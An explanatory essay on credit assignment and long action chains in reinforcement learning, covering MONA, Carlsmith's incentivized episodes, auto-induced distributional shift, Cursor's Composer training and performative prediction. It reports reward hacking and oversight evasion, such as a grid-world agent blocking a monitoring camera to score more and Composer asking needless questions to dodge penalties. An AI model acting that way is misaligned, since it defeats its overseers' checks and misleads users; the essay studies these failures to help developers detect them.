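The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world to study longer chains. An agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for every step it takes. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but the agent can deliver both if it first pushes a box in front of the camera to block its view. This earns it almost one more point overall, because the extra steps lose it only a few hundredths of a point.

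The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the agent's training counted. At one step, which corresponds to MONA, the agent delivered a single box. With more steps, it blocked the camera more often. They also built a version with partly transparent boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the more steps of future reward its training could count before it began to cheat.

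This is the clearest evidence that the length of a harmful plan matters, although the main results came from a method that calculates the best policy directly instead of learning it by trial and error. A neural network trained by trial and error also learned to cheat under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

Looking further ahead does not always increase the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91. The two-step agent follows a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly at the third. Only an agent that considers the whole episode is sure to do at least as well as the others.

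Agents can also fail to coordinate over several actions even when they have an incentive to do so. In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to do this, including hiding information about their limits in the size of their bids, but eventually settled on bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the more complicated learning set-up, a plausible but untested explanation.

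MONA doesn't change how many actions shape the outcome. The tests affect the program's score under both methods, but only ordinary training credits the tests for that effect. Both methods gave the same rewards at the same steps, so they didn't differ in how long the agent waited for a reward. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to set up later rewards when training gives their earlier actions credit for them. They don't show how quickly the effect grows as the chain gets longer, or whether the behaviour becomes a lasting motivation.

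### More decisions in the same amount of time

Another way to isolate the effect of the number of decisions is to keep the total time fixed and let the agent act more often, for example fifty times a second instead of ten. In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) found that this made learning harder for a common family of methods, even though it should only help, since the agent can react sooner and can always repeat its last action.

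Those methods use *Q-learning*, which estimates the total future reward of each available action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the manager expects to earn about $460 over the next month, and a price of $6 earns the shop $2 a day more than a price of $5. If the manager sets a price for a whole day, choosing $6 raises the estimate by $2. If the shop is always open and the manager sets a new price every hour, choosing $6 raises it by only about 8 cents. If an estimate is off by 50 cents, the manager can still identify the better daily price, but it can't reliably identify the better hourly one.

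Tallec and colleagues prove that the difference in value between actions shrinks in proportion to the length of each step. If the agent could act continuously, the difference would disappear, and the estimates could not be used to choose between actions. They propose learning the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action, and dividing that advantage by the length of the step. In the shop, choosing $6 would then have an advantage of $2 a day, however often the manager sets a price.

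Acting more often also weakens exploration. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. If the manager tries random prices every hour, their effects largely average out over a month, so it rarely discovers what happens when the price stays high for a week. Tallec and colleagues show that, as the time between actions shrinks, this kind of exploration stops producing any variation in what the agent experiences. Their method uses random changes that persist for some time.

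The usual discount factor also makes an agent more short-sighted when it acts more often, even if the task stays the same. A factor of 0.99 per action gives a planning range of about 100 actions, which is ten seconds at ten actions a second but only two seconds at fifty. Tallec and colleagues adjusted the factor to keep the range constant in seconds, so this effect can't explain their results.

One study compared a new method with DDPG, a Q-learning method for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. With shorter time steps, DDPG performed worse on two tasks, controlling a four-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah", and its results became more variable on a third, swinging a pendulum upright. The new method handled shorter steps well on three tasks, but it was unclear whether it did so on the half-cheetah, and noise obscured the results on the remaining task. This is reasonable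 evidence that more decisions can make learning harder even when the task lasts no longer.

The study left out the policy-gradient methods that developers often use to train language models. Although these methods don't have to rank actions by their estimated values, they must divide a reward among more actions when more of them affect the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for language models, warns that no general formula links the number of decisions to the noise in the updates.

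The earlier example of the adviser choosing between $5 and $6 shows why. If *p* is the probability of choosing $6, each choice contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) to the update before the program multiplies it by the reward. When the two options are equally likely, one choice contributes 0.25 and thirty contribute 7.5. When the policy already chooses $6 with 99 percent probability, one choice contributes about 0.01 and thirty contribute about 0.3, only slightly more than one choice between equally likely options. The noise therefore depends on how many decisions are still uncertain, as well as on how the reward varies with them.

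### Errors that build up along a chain

In Tallec and colleagues' experiments, each action mattered less as the number of actions grew. But a long task can also require many actions to all be right. The number of possible solutions then often grows exponentially with the task's length, according to *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example that works like a combination lock. At each position in the lock, the agent chooses between two actions. The right action moves it forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end. An agent choosing at random would get through a 20-position lock without a mistake about once in a million attempts, and the paper's locks have 256 to 4,096 positions.

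The agent was given data covering every position in the lock, so it didn't have to find the right actions by exploring. It still had trouble working out from the data which actions were best. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each position from its estimate for the next one, so an error near the end of the lock affects the estimates for all earlier positions, and further errors add to it along the way.

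Park and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before relying on an estimate. For a lock with 4,096 positions, this shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64. As the locks got longer, ordinary Q-learning's performance dropped faster than the 64-step version's. They used no discount factor, so the distant goal kept its full weight, unlike in the long mazes where Ni and colleagues found that learning failed.

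In both versions, every action still had to be right, so the experiment changed how many times the training method built one estimate on another, but not how many of the agent's own actions shaped the outcome. It shows that some of the difficulty of a long chain comes from the training method, and that a better method can remove part of that difficulty.

The same paper tested simulated robots on four harder tasks, including moving eight cubes and walking a humanoid through a maze. The robots learned from up to a billion steps of recorded behaviour, about a thousand times more than usual. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. The paper tested larger networks with only one method, and a network about 35 times larger still did not master the tasks.

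Methods that shortened the chain of estimates, or split the policy's work into shorter stretches, improved much more with additional data. These tasks are more realistic than the lock, but longer tasks can also be harder in other ways, so the lock gives clearer evidence about the cause.

### How much experience a longer task requires

In theoretical work, how much more experience a longer task requires depends on what makes it longer. In the bandit model of Qin and colleagues, a reward can depend on at most *s* actions, each up to *h* rounds back. In the terms used here, *h* limits the step delay and *s* limits the causal chain length.

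Qin and colleagues give methods whose regret doesn't grow polynomially with *h*, meaning in proportion to *h*, its square or any similar power. The methods rely on only a few of the actions mattering, though the learner doesn't know in advance which ones. If three matter, extending *h* from 100 to 1,000 rounds raises the number of possible sets from about 160,000 to 166 million. But in problems like this, the data needed to find the right set usually grow with the logarithm of that number, which rises only from about 12 to 19.

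This supports the view that distance alone need not make learning much harder. However, the model is linear, so the contributions of the actions add up. It does not cover tasks like the key and door, where actions interact.

In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues presented a method for tasks in which actions can affect later situations. The amount of experience it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps in an episode. This disproved Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that the growth must be at least polynomial, as it was for all methods known at the time.

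The result holds for *tabular* problems, which have few enough situations to list in a table. It also assumes that the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whatever the episode's length. The manager therefore has to come within, say, 5 percent of the largest possible profit, whether the episode lasts a day or a month. Without this scaling, a month's profit would be harder to estimate to the nearest dollar than a day's, simply because the amounts are larger.

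Wang and colleagues proved a *minimax* result, which compares the hardest long problems with the hardest short ones, so a particular task can still become much harder when it gets longer. The result measures how much data is needed, not how much computation, and the method evaluates every policy in a chosen set, which could be enormous.

Because of these limits, Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues showed how little data a specially designed method needs when it can list every situation. Park and colleagues tested common methods that had to estimate values with neural networks, and found that even a billion steps of data were not enough.

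Theorists usually count experience in episodes, however long each one lasts, and this also matters for delayed rewards. Suppose the shop manager's task grew from 30 daily prices to 300, and the number of episodes it needed grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prices. It would need about 1.7 times as many episodes, each ten times as long, so learning from one episode after another would take about 17 times as long.

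## When separately trained sessions form one causal chain

The shop manager's thirty prices clearly belong to one task, because its developers reward them all with one profit figure. A chain is harder to notice when an assistant talks with the same user in several conversations. Its developers may train on each conversation separately and call the task one-step, even though what the assistant does in one conversation affects what it can achieve in the next.

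### Two sessions with the same user

Suppose an assistant that can save notes meets a new user on day 0 and again on day 7. In the first session, it can start work at once or first ask how the user likes things done and save the answers. In the second, it can consult those notes or ignore them. Each session contains many messages, but only these two decisions matter here. The developers record the user's rating of each session and the number of days the user was active in the thirty days after the first session.

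| First session | Second session | Rating of first session | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts work at once | Has no notes | 8 | 10 |
| Asks first | Ignores the notes | 6 | 8 |
| Asks first | Consults the notes | 6 | 18 |

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant asks first, and *q* the probability that it consults its notes when it has some. The expected number of active days is

*J* = 10(1 − *p*) + *p*[8(1 − *q*) + 18*q*] = 10 + *p*(10*q* − 2)

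Asking more often therefore changes *J* at a rate of 10*q* − 2, and consulting more often changes it at a rate of 10*p*. Asking raises activity only if *q* is above 0.2.

Under an *own-result rule*, the developers reward each session with its own rating. The first session's expected rating is 8 − 2*p*, so training discourages asking, regardless of *q*. Even an assistant that always consults its notes would learn not to make them, and each user would have eight fewer active days.

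Under a *first-session rule*, the developers credit the thirty-day result to the first session only. The push toward asking is now 10*q* − 2, which is −1 if the assistant consults its notes one time in ten (*q* = 0.1) and +4 if it does so six times in ten (*q* = 0.6). Training finds the first-session behavior that works best given how the assistant currently behaves in the second session. If *q* starts at 0.1 and nothing else raises it, the assistant learns to start work at once and stays at 10 active days.

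Under a *both-sessions rule*, the developers credit the thirty-day result to both decisions. Writing *Y* for the active days, *b* for a baseline, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the decisions, the update is

∇*J* = E[(*Y* − *b*) ∇log π(*a*₁)] + E[(*Y* − *b*) ∇log π(*a*₂)]

The first-session rule keeps only the first term, so at any given moment the two thirty-day rules push the first session in the same direction by the same amount. But the both-sessions rule also raises *q*, because consulting the notes brings 18 active days and ignoring them brings 8. Once *q* passes 0.2, training starts to favour asking, and the assistant can reach 18 days. Progress is slow if the assistant rarely asks at the start, because it then rarely has notes to practise with.

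| Rule | Push on asking when *q* = 0.1 | Push on asking when *q* = 0.6 | Does the thirty-day result raise *q*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-result | −2 rating points | −2 rating points | No |
| First-session | −1 day | +4 days | No |
| Both-sessions | −1 day | +4 days | Yes |

Both thirty-day rules reward the first decision after thirty days, so the delay can't explain why the rules lead to different results.

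Mixed rules can also produce the two-step plan. Suppose the developers use the first-session rule but also train the second session on its own rating, and users give higher ratings when the assistant consults its notes. The ratings raise *q*, and the assistant then learns from the thirty-day result to ask. It thus learns to prepare in one session for what it will do in the next, even though neither reward covers both decisions.

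### When a chain is hidden

Developers can adopt the both-sessions rule without meaning to. A natural way to train on late outcomes is to credit every session with the user's activity over the following thirty days. Each row of training data then contains a situation, a session and a result, as in a contextual bandit. The row for day 0 doesn't show that its thirty days include another session with the same assistant.

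Such data can conceal a chain only if the sessions affect one another. The assistant's notes are one way this can happen, but deleting them would leave others. The user remembers the first session, and may return with more ambitious requests or not return at all. Any documents or code from the first session are still there in the second. If the sessions merely added separate contributions to the user's activity, like the bread and paint prices, each would be a one-step problem.

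The reward credited to a session also has to include outcomes from later sessions. If the developers counted only the first three days after each session, the first session's reward would not include anything that happened in the session on day 7.

Finally, the same policy has to act in both sessions. If a human employee handled the second session, the employee's decisions would be part of the assistant's environment, and the first session would be a one-step problem with a late reward. The policy can be updated between sessions, since training is still improving one network for both.

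Developers can look for a hidden chain by comparing how sessions begin under different versions of the assistant. If users of one version start their second session with more notes than users of another, or return less often, the policy is influencing its own future inputs, which violates the central assumption of a bandit problem.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith separates two ideas that people tend to conflate when they use the word "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, that developers call an episode and reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the model to optimize the action's consequences. Its length depends on which consequences can influence the updates to the network. If training runs for six months, the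 incentivized episode can't be longer than that, because no update could have depended on anything later, but it may be much shorter.

For the two-session assistant, the intuitive episode is one session. Under the own-result rule, the first session's incentivized episode ends with its rating, so it matches the intuitive episode. Under either thirty-day rule, the first session's incentivized episode lasts thirty days and also includes the second session. Under any of these rules, a trained model may still come to care about consequences beyond the incentivized episode.

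The length of an incentivized episode is measured in time, so you can't tell from it how many times the agent itself acts during the episode. The pricing adviser also has a thirty-day incentivized episode, but it acts only once during that time.

Carlsmith warns that the unit a developer intuitively treats as an episode may not be the incentivized episode, meaning the span of time over which training pushes the model to optimize. His example is a language model that learns to predict text. The usual way of training transformers also rewards computation at one token that helps with later tokens, so a developer who treats each predicted token as an episode would be wrong to conclude that nothing pushes the model to look further ahead.

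### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods produce agents that respond to consequences beyond the intended episode. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a single agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see.

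| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by ½ and raises it in the next by 1. An agent earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which should make each round its own episode. They regarded defection as correct for such a short-sighted learner.

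Simple policy-gradient learners did defect. Counting one later round, training with a discount factor of γ credits cooperation with γ − ½ relative to defection, so cooperation gains credit only if γ is above ½, and it always loses at γ = 0. The extra reward of 1 after a cooperative round doesn't favor cooperation in the round when it arrives, because the agent draws each move without seeing the previous one. The extra 1 goes to cooperation and defection alike, and it averages out like a baseline.

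Some learners trained with Q-learning cooperated, although their discount factor was also 0. Their method tracks the average reward so far for each move and chooses the move with the higher average, except in a tenth of rounds, when it chooses at random. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −½, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. A run of defections lowers the average for defecting until the learner switches to cooperation. Occasional random defections then earn ½ and raise the average for defecting again, so the two averages stay close together.

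Ten of the thirty Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time, with averages near −0.07 for both cooperating and defecting. The others settled on defection, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Krueger and colleagues started each learner in a cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, the learners always defected. Cooperation still appeared in runs of 50,000 rounds, though the researchers had no proof that it would last forever.

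The Q-learners misestimated the current round's reward because their own habits determined which rewards they saw. Training never credited their actions with the next round's reward. An agent can therefore act as if it were investing in future reward without estimating that reward.

### Selection between versions

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their network weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward in the last round before each replacement. The learners still updated with a discount factor of 0, but they often cooperated when populations were large and replacement was frequent.

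Selection had this effect in two ways. When several rounds passed between replacements, learners that had cooperated earlier collected higher rewards in the round used for selection. When the program selected after every round, a cooperating learner had probably also cooperated in the round before, so it was more likely to be in the favourable situation. A newly defecting learner gains ½ once and then falls to −½, below the 0 that steady cooperators earn. To test the first explanation, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised the total reward over several rounds. This also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

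The same problem appeared outside games, in a test where a program had to predict two random numbers. Each averaged 0, so the best prediction for both was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. Under ordinary training the program did not exploit this, but population-based training often led it to give up accuracy now for easier predictions later.

*Context swapping* largely removed the effect in both tests. It moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. When small populations went through selection every round, learners still cooperated on up to about 20 percent of moves.

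Developers can create similar pressure when they choose between versions of an assistant. Suppose they train twenty versions with the own-result rule and keep the one whose users are most active after thirty days. Each update discourages asking, but if every user stays with one version, the selection favours versions that ask and then consult their notes. If the developers instead assign a version at random for each session, the notes one version makes will often go to a competing version, much as in context swapping.

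The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to matter much less than the updates themselves, which seems right when developers choose among a few versions. The strongest results in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, came from populations of up to a thousand, with network weights copied repeatedly.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could change its readers' interests and drive some readers away. With population-based training, its predictions became accurate sooner, but the readership also changed faster and its interests shifted more. The extra changes appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 percent. Context swapping did not help here, probably because the copies of the readership drifted apart, so a learner moved to another copy faced a different task. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations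 would change readers, so the results show how selection can amplify such effects, but not how large they are in real services.

### How Spotify separates repeated recommendations

The earlier Spotify work behind the podcast shelf in *Impatient Bandits* scores recommendations separately, even though a recommender that sees the same person every day appears to meet all the conditions for a hidden chain. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) start with a multi-step model in which today's recommendations can affect how the user responds to later ones. They then ask how much one recommendation is worth if Spotify's existing system makes all the others, today and in future.

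Estimating that value directly would require an enormous amount of data. Maystre and colleagues compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. They make the problem manageable with three main assumptions:

- The reward is a sum over podcasts. In their system, each podcast counts once for every day on which the user listens to it.
- Recommending one podcast doesn't affect future listening to any other podcast.
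- A recommendation affects future listening to its own podcast only through the user's updated listening history with it. A user who discovers a podcast through a recommendation is therefore as likely to return as a similar user who found it by searching.

Apart from a term that is the same for every podcast, the value of recommending podcast *a* is then

[*P*(listen if recommended) − *P*(listen otherwise)] × [1 + γ(*V*₁ − *V*₀)]

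The probabilities refer to listening today. *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the expected numbers of later listening days if the user does or doesn't listen today, and γ is the daily probability that the user stays with the service.

Suppose γ is close to 1 and recommending a celebrity interview raises the chance that someone tries it by 20 percentage points. If trying it adds half a day of later listening, the total is 1.5 days, counting the day they try it, and the recommendation is worth 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 days. Recommending a history series might raise the chance by only 10 percentage points, but if trying it adds three later days, the recommendation is worth 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 days. The system should recommend the history series, although the user is less likely to try it.

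The formula still accounts for later recommendations, because *V*₁ includes the listening that results when the existing system reminds the user of the podcast next week. Maystre and colleagues point out that a first recommendation may be very valuable only if later ones bring the podcast up again. Their method holds those later choices fixed while it improves the current one, just as the first-session rule holds *q* fixed. If Spotify repeated the process after every improvement, later estimates would reflect the improved choices, and the system could learn a plan over several recommendations even though each update looks like a one-step problem.

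The assumption that podcasts don't affect one another is the most doubtful. If a new podcast gains five listening days but takes three from the user's old favourite, the formula counts five days when the true gain is two. Maystre and colleagues accept that this substitution probably happens. They also mention that a poor recommendation can annoy a user enough to close the app, and that a good one can make the user more willing to try others.

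The live results suggest that the simplification was still worthwhile. In one randomised test, listening time attributable to recommendations over sixty days was 81 percent higher for affected users than under a system that maximised the chance of an immediate listen. In a larger test, total podcast listening also increased, so the recommendations did not just move listening from one podcast to another. In offline experiments, the structured model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one. These results show that the assumptions are useful for choosing podcasts, but don't establish whether they are true.

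### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor trains Composer on conversations with real users, where one session can affect the next because the code Composer writes becomes part of the project it works on later. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the network, tests it, and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user who returns after a week could be using a version more than thirty releases newer.

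Jackson and colleagues use short cycles to keep the data nearly on-policy, but the rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch. They report that, in a test against the previous version, an improved Composer 1.5 had 2.28 percent more of its edits stay in users' code, drew 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and cut response times by 10.3 percent.

Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, so most of Composer's rewards probably come too early to include effects on a session the following week. But shorter chains within a conversation have already caused a problem. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues note that the incentive never reversed, so the share of replies with edits would have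 kept falling steeply if they had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

They don't publish the original formula, but a simple one would have the same effect. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so a question scores higher even if the answer won't help. If the answer leaves the odds unchanged, a second question also scores higher than an edit.

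Crediting the question with the later edit would remove this advantage. A question that changes nothing would be worth −0.2, the same as making the edit at once, while one that raises the chance of a good edit to 70 percent would be worth 0.4. Ignoring later actions can lead to too little preparation or too much postponement, depending on the immediate reward for delaying. The own-result rule discourages useful questions in the two-session example, while a similar rule at Cursor seems to have encouraged useless ones.

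A zero reward for doing nothing can be harmless, as it is for Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting the next edit. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the user is more than 25 percent likely to accept it. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. After Tab holds back a poor suggestion, there is usually nothing left to do, whereas Composer's question leaves the user's task unfinished and moves the risky edit into a later reply.

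Longer tasks will bring more of these decisions under one reward. Suppose Composer now takes 20 actions in the hour before a user responds. At the same pace, it would take 120 actions in a six-hour background task before the user responded, and edits that the user once judged separately would share one score.

Cursor already trains its Composer model across some breaks of this kind. A very long task doesn't fit in Composer's context window, so the model stops at a set length, writes a summary and continues from that. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward applies to every token in the series, including the summaries. This is the both-sessions rule, with the summary in place of the assistant's notes. A summary that leaves out something important gets a lower reward when the later work fails.

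Compared with a carefully written prompt for summaries, this training halved the errors caused by shortening the context and produced summaries with about a fifth as many tokens. In one case, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the video game *Doom* running on an unusual simulated processor, and condensed more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 along the way. A developer who treated each stretch between summaries as a separate episode would miss the causal chain connecting them.

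A single score for such a long series carries little information about any one decision. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of one failed tool call among hundreds, which hardly changes the final reward. The training program therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to respond at that point, without the hint, more as it would have with the hint. This corrects local mistakes without waiting for the final score, but someone or something has to recognise the mistake first.

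### Whose actions count after delegation

An agent can also lengthen the process behind its reward by starting another process that keeps acting on its own. Suppose the shop manager writes a pricing program on the first morning and lets it set the price for thirty days. The program's later prices affect the profit, but the trained policy doesn't choose them, so the chain length is 1. The program can still raise the price whenever stock runs low, so the manager has to work out good responses to situations it hasn't seen yet. A task with a chain length of 1 can therefore still need a lot of planning, because the agent can't rely on making a better decision later.

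The same reasoning applies when the agent launches other AI models that training leaves unchanged. *AOrchestra* (2026) treats delegation to a subagent as one tool call by the main agent. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator, which plans and delegates, and treats the models that do the work as part of the orchestrator's environment. In *DynaFlow* (2026), the main agent writes an entire workflow for its subagents as a single action. The subagents stay fixed, and the main agent learns from example workflows that led to correct final answers.

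When subagents use the network being trained, their decisions are the policy's own actions, even though they happen in separate conversations with different instructions. *Who Deserves the Reward?*, for example, uses one shared network as both planner and workers, and gives the final reward to all of them.

Suppose an orchestrator acts once to launch five subagents, and each takes 20 actions that affect the result.

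| What the orchestrator launches | Own actions that shape the reward |
|---|---|
| A fixed program | 1 |
| Five copies of a model that training leaves unchanged | 1 |
| Five copies of the network in training | 101 |
| Five copies of a second network, trained separately | 1 for the orchestrator's network and 100 for the workers' |

The last row describes two learners that are part of each other's environment. The orchestrator's task can change as the workers improve, even if its own actions stay the same.

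*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) divides credit among workers by removing one worker's contribution and checking whether the final answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the difference in the score. Like the replacement test, this misses redundant contributions, so if two workers both find the answer, neither receives credit. The method approximates the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that compares all combinations of workers. The Shapley value would give each of these two workers half the credit, but calculating it would take far more runs.

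With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method that gave every agent the same final reward. The method also rewarded valid tool calls, so better credit assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

Which decisions count as a system's own actions can change during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5. The model's orchestrator can launch up to 100 subagents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. Moonshot kept the subagents frozen at first and later trained them jointly with the orchestrator. While the subagents are frozen, only the orchestrator's decisions are own actions. Once joint training begins, the subagents' decisions are own actions too, although users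 might see the same system doing the same tasks.

Developers sometimes freeze the subagents but replace them every week with the latest version of the orchestrator's network. The subagents' decisions then change as training proceeds, even though the subagents receive no credit for them. The first-session rule still applies, but *q* changes once a week. The orchestrator can learn to prepare for what its newer copies do, but the final reward doesn't directly train those copies to use that preparation.

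Programs and subagents can also call the trained policy back. If the shop manager's pricing program runs on its own for fourteen days and then calls the manager for a new pricing rule, the manager's own actions on day 0 and day 14 both affect the month's profit. The chain length is 2, even if the developers record two separate sessions.

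## When training on late outcomes lengthens what an agent cares about

The two-session assistant can learn to save notes because they raise a score that arrives on day 30. A developer who saw this might conclude that the assistant now cares about day 30. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The reward depends on consequences at day 30.
2. Training therefore favours actions with good consequences at day 30.
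3. The policy finds those actions by representing the consequences and pursuing them.
4. It goes on pursuing distant consequences in new tasks, and makes plans of several steps to reach them.

Developers can check the premises about reward and training by examining the set-up. The other two premises are about what happens inside the agent and how it behaves in other settings, and a high training score doesn't establish either.

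### Late scores without late consequences

A reward can arrive late without depending on anything that happens late. Suppose a forecaster is rewarded for accurately estimating last month's inflation, and the statistics office publishes the figure in thirty days. The reward has to wait for the figure, but the price changes were over before the forecaster made the estimate.

A forecast about next month is different, because its score depends on something that hasn't happened yet. But if nobody sees the forecast, it can't change the event, so training favours accurate forecasts, and the forecaster can't improve its score by influencing what happens at day 30.

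The pricing adviser satisfies the premises about reward and training because its price affects sales throughout the month, so it is a better test of whether a policy trained this way has to look ahead.

### Cues in place of foresight

Suppose the adviser's two prices earn the following amounts in an ordinary spring month:

| Price | Days 1 to 10 | Days 11 to 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
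| $6 | $160 | $300 | $460 |

One version of the adviser predicts sales for each day and picks the price with the higher total. Another has only learned that $6 scores well in spring when stock is normal. Both recommend $6 and earn the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't favor the version that looks ahead.

A developer could tell the two versions apart by adding that the shop will close for good after day 10. The version that predicts sales would switch to $5, while the one relying on the season would still recommend $6. Cues like the season work best when training covers few kinds of situation. If the shops, products and closing dates varied a lot, a network would need a huge number of separate cues, and predicting the consequences would become the easier way to score well.

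Switching to $5 would show that the adviser predicts consequences, but not which ones it aims for, because an adviser aiming for a high score and one aiming for a profitable shop would both recommend $5. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from instead of signs of the disease. The post warns that a model can likewise learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards.

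Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists further motives that could fit the same training. A model might want reinforcement for each action, or it might want developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. The first motive extends only to the next update, while the second has no obvious end date.

An agent can also learn well from delayed rewards without preferring them. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* reports that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, learned better than other rats when a reward followed an action after a delay. But the damaged rats became less willing to wait for a large reward when they could have a small one immediately, although this difference was not yet statistically significant in the first seven sessions after surgery. Rats are weak evidence about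 neural networks, but the result is a reason not to treat success with late rewards as a sign of patience.

### One action gives no practice in planning

Ordinary training in the MONA experiments rewarded agents for preparing later moves. The adviser has no later move, so its training can't reward this. At most, the adviser gets better at predicting how a market develops over thirty days.

This doesn't fully rule out multi-step plans in new tasks, because current language models have usually learned some planning before such training begins. If thirty-day rewards taught a model to care about monthly profit, and a developer then put it in charge of a shop, it could use its existing planning ability to pursue that profit. But it is uncertain whether one-step training would give a model that aim, since the adviser can also succeed by relying on cues, without caring about profit.

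### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast is harder to reconcile with the view that agents need a chain of actions before they have a reason to influence the world. The forecaster acts once and then waits, but people read the forecast and respond to it, which can change the outcome.

Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, thought economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that three later scholars replied that some forecast will still match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. *Performative prediction* is the modern name for predictions that affect what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose house-price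 estimates directly affect sale prices.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability *p* that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a small bank within thirty days. The forecast worries people, so the true chance of a run becomes

*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

A forecast of 50 percent leads to a 50 percent chance of the event, so the two match. But the forecaster is rewarded for a low Brier score, and its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the chance of the event given that forecast.

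| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.244 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only forecast that matches the resulting probability of a bank run has the worst expected score, because it leaves the run as uncertain as possible. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent score equally well, although a forecast of 0 calms the customers and a forecast of 100 makes a run almost certain. Reinforcement learning on this score would push a forecaster that starts at 60 percent towards 100, because slightly higher forecasts score slightly better.

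Repeatedly refitting a model to new data, another common way of training, would not do this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to past data, release it, and find that the release has changed the data. If the bank's forecaster starts by predicting a 60 percent chance of a run, runs occur 58 percent of the time. Developers who refit the forecast to that figure then see runs 56.4 percent of the time, and with further refitting the forecast gradually settles at 50 percent. Refitting treats the outcomes as given, whereas reinforcement learning credits the forecast with its effect on them.

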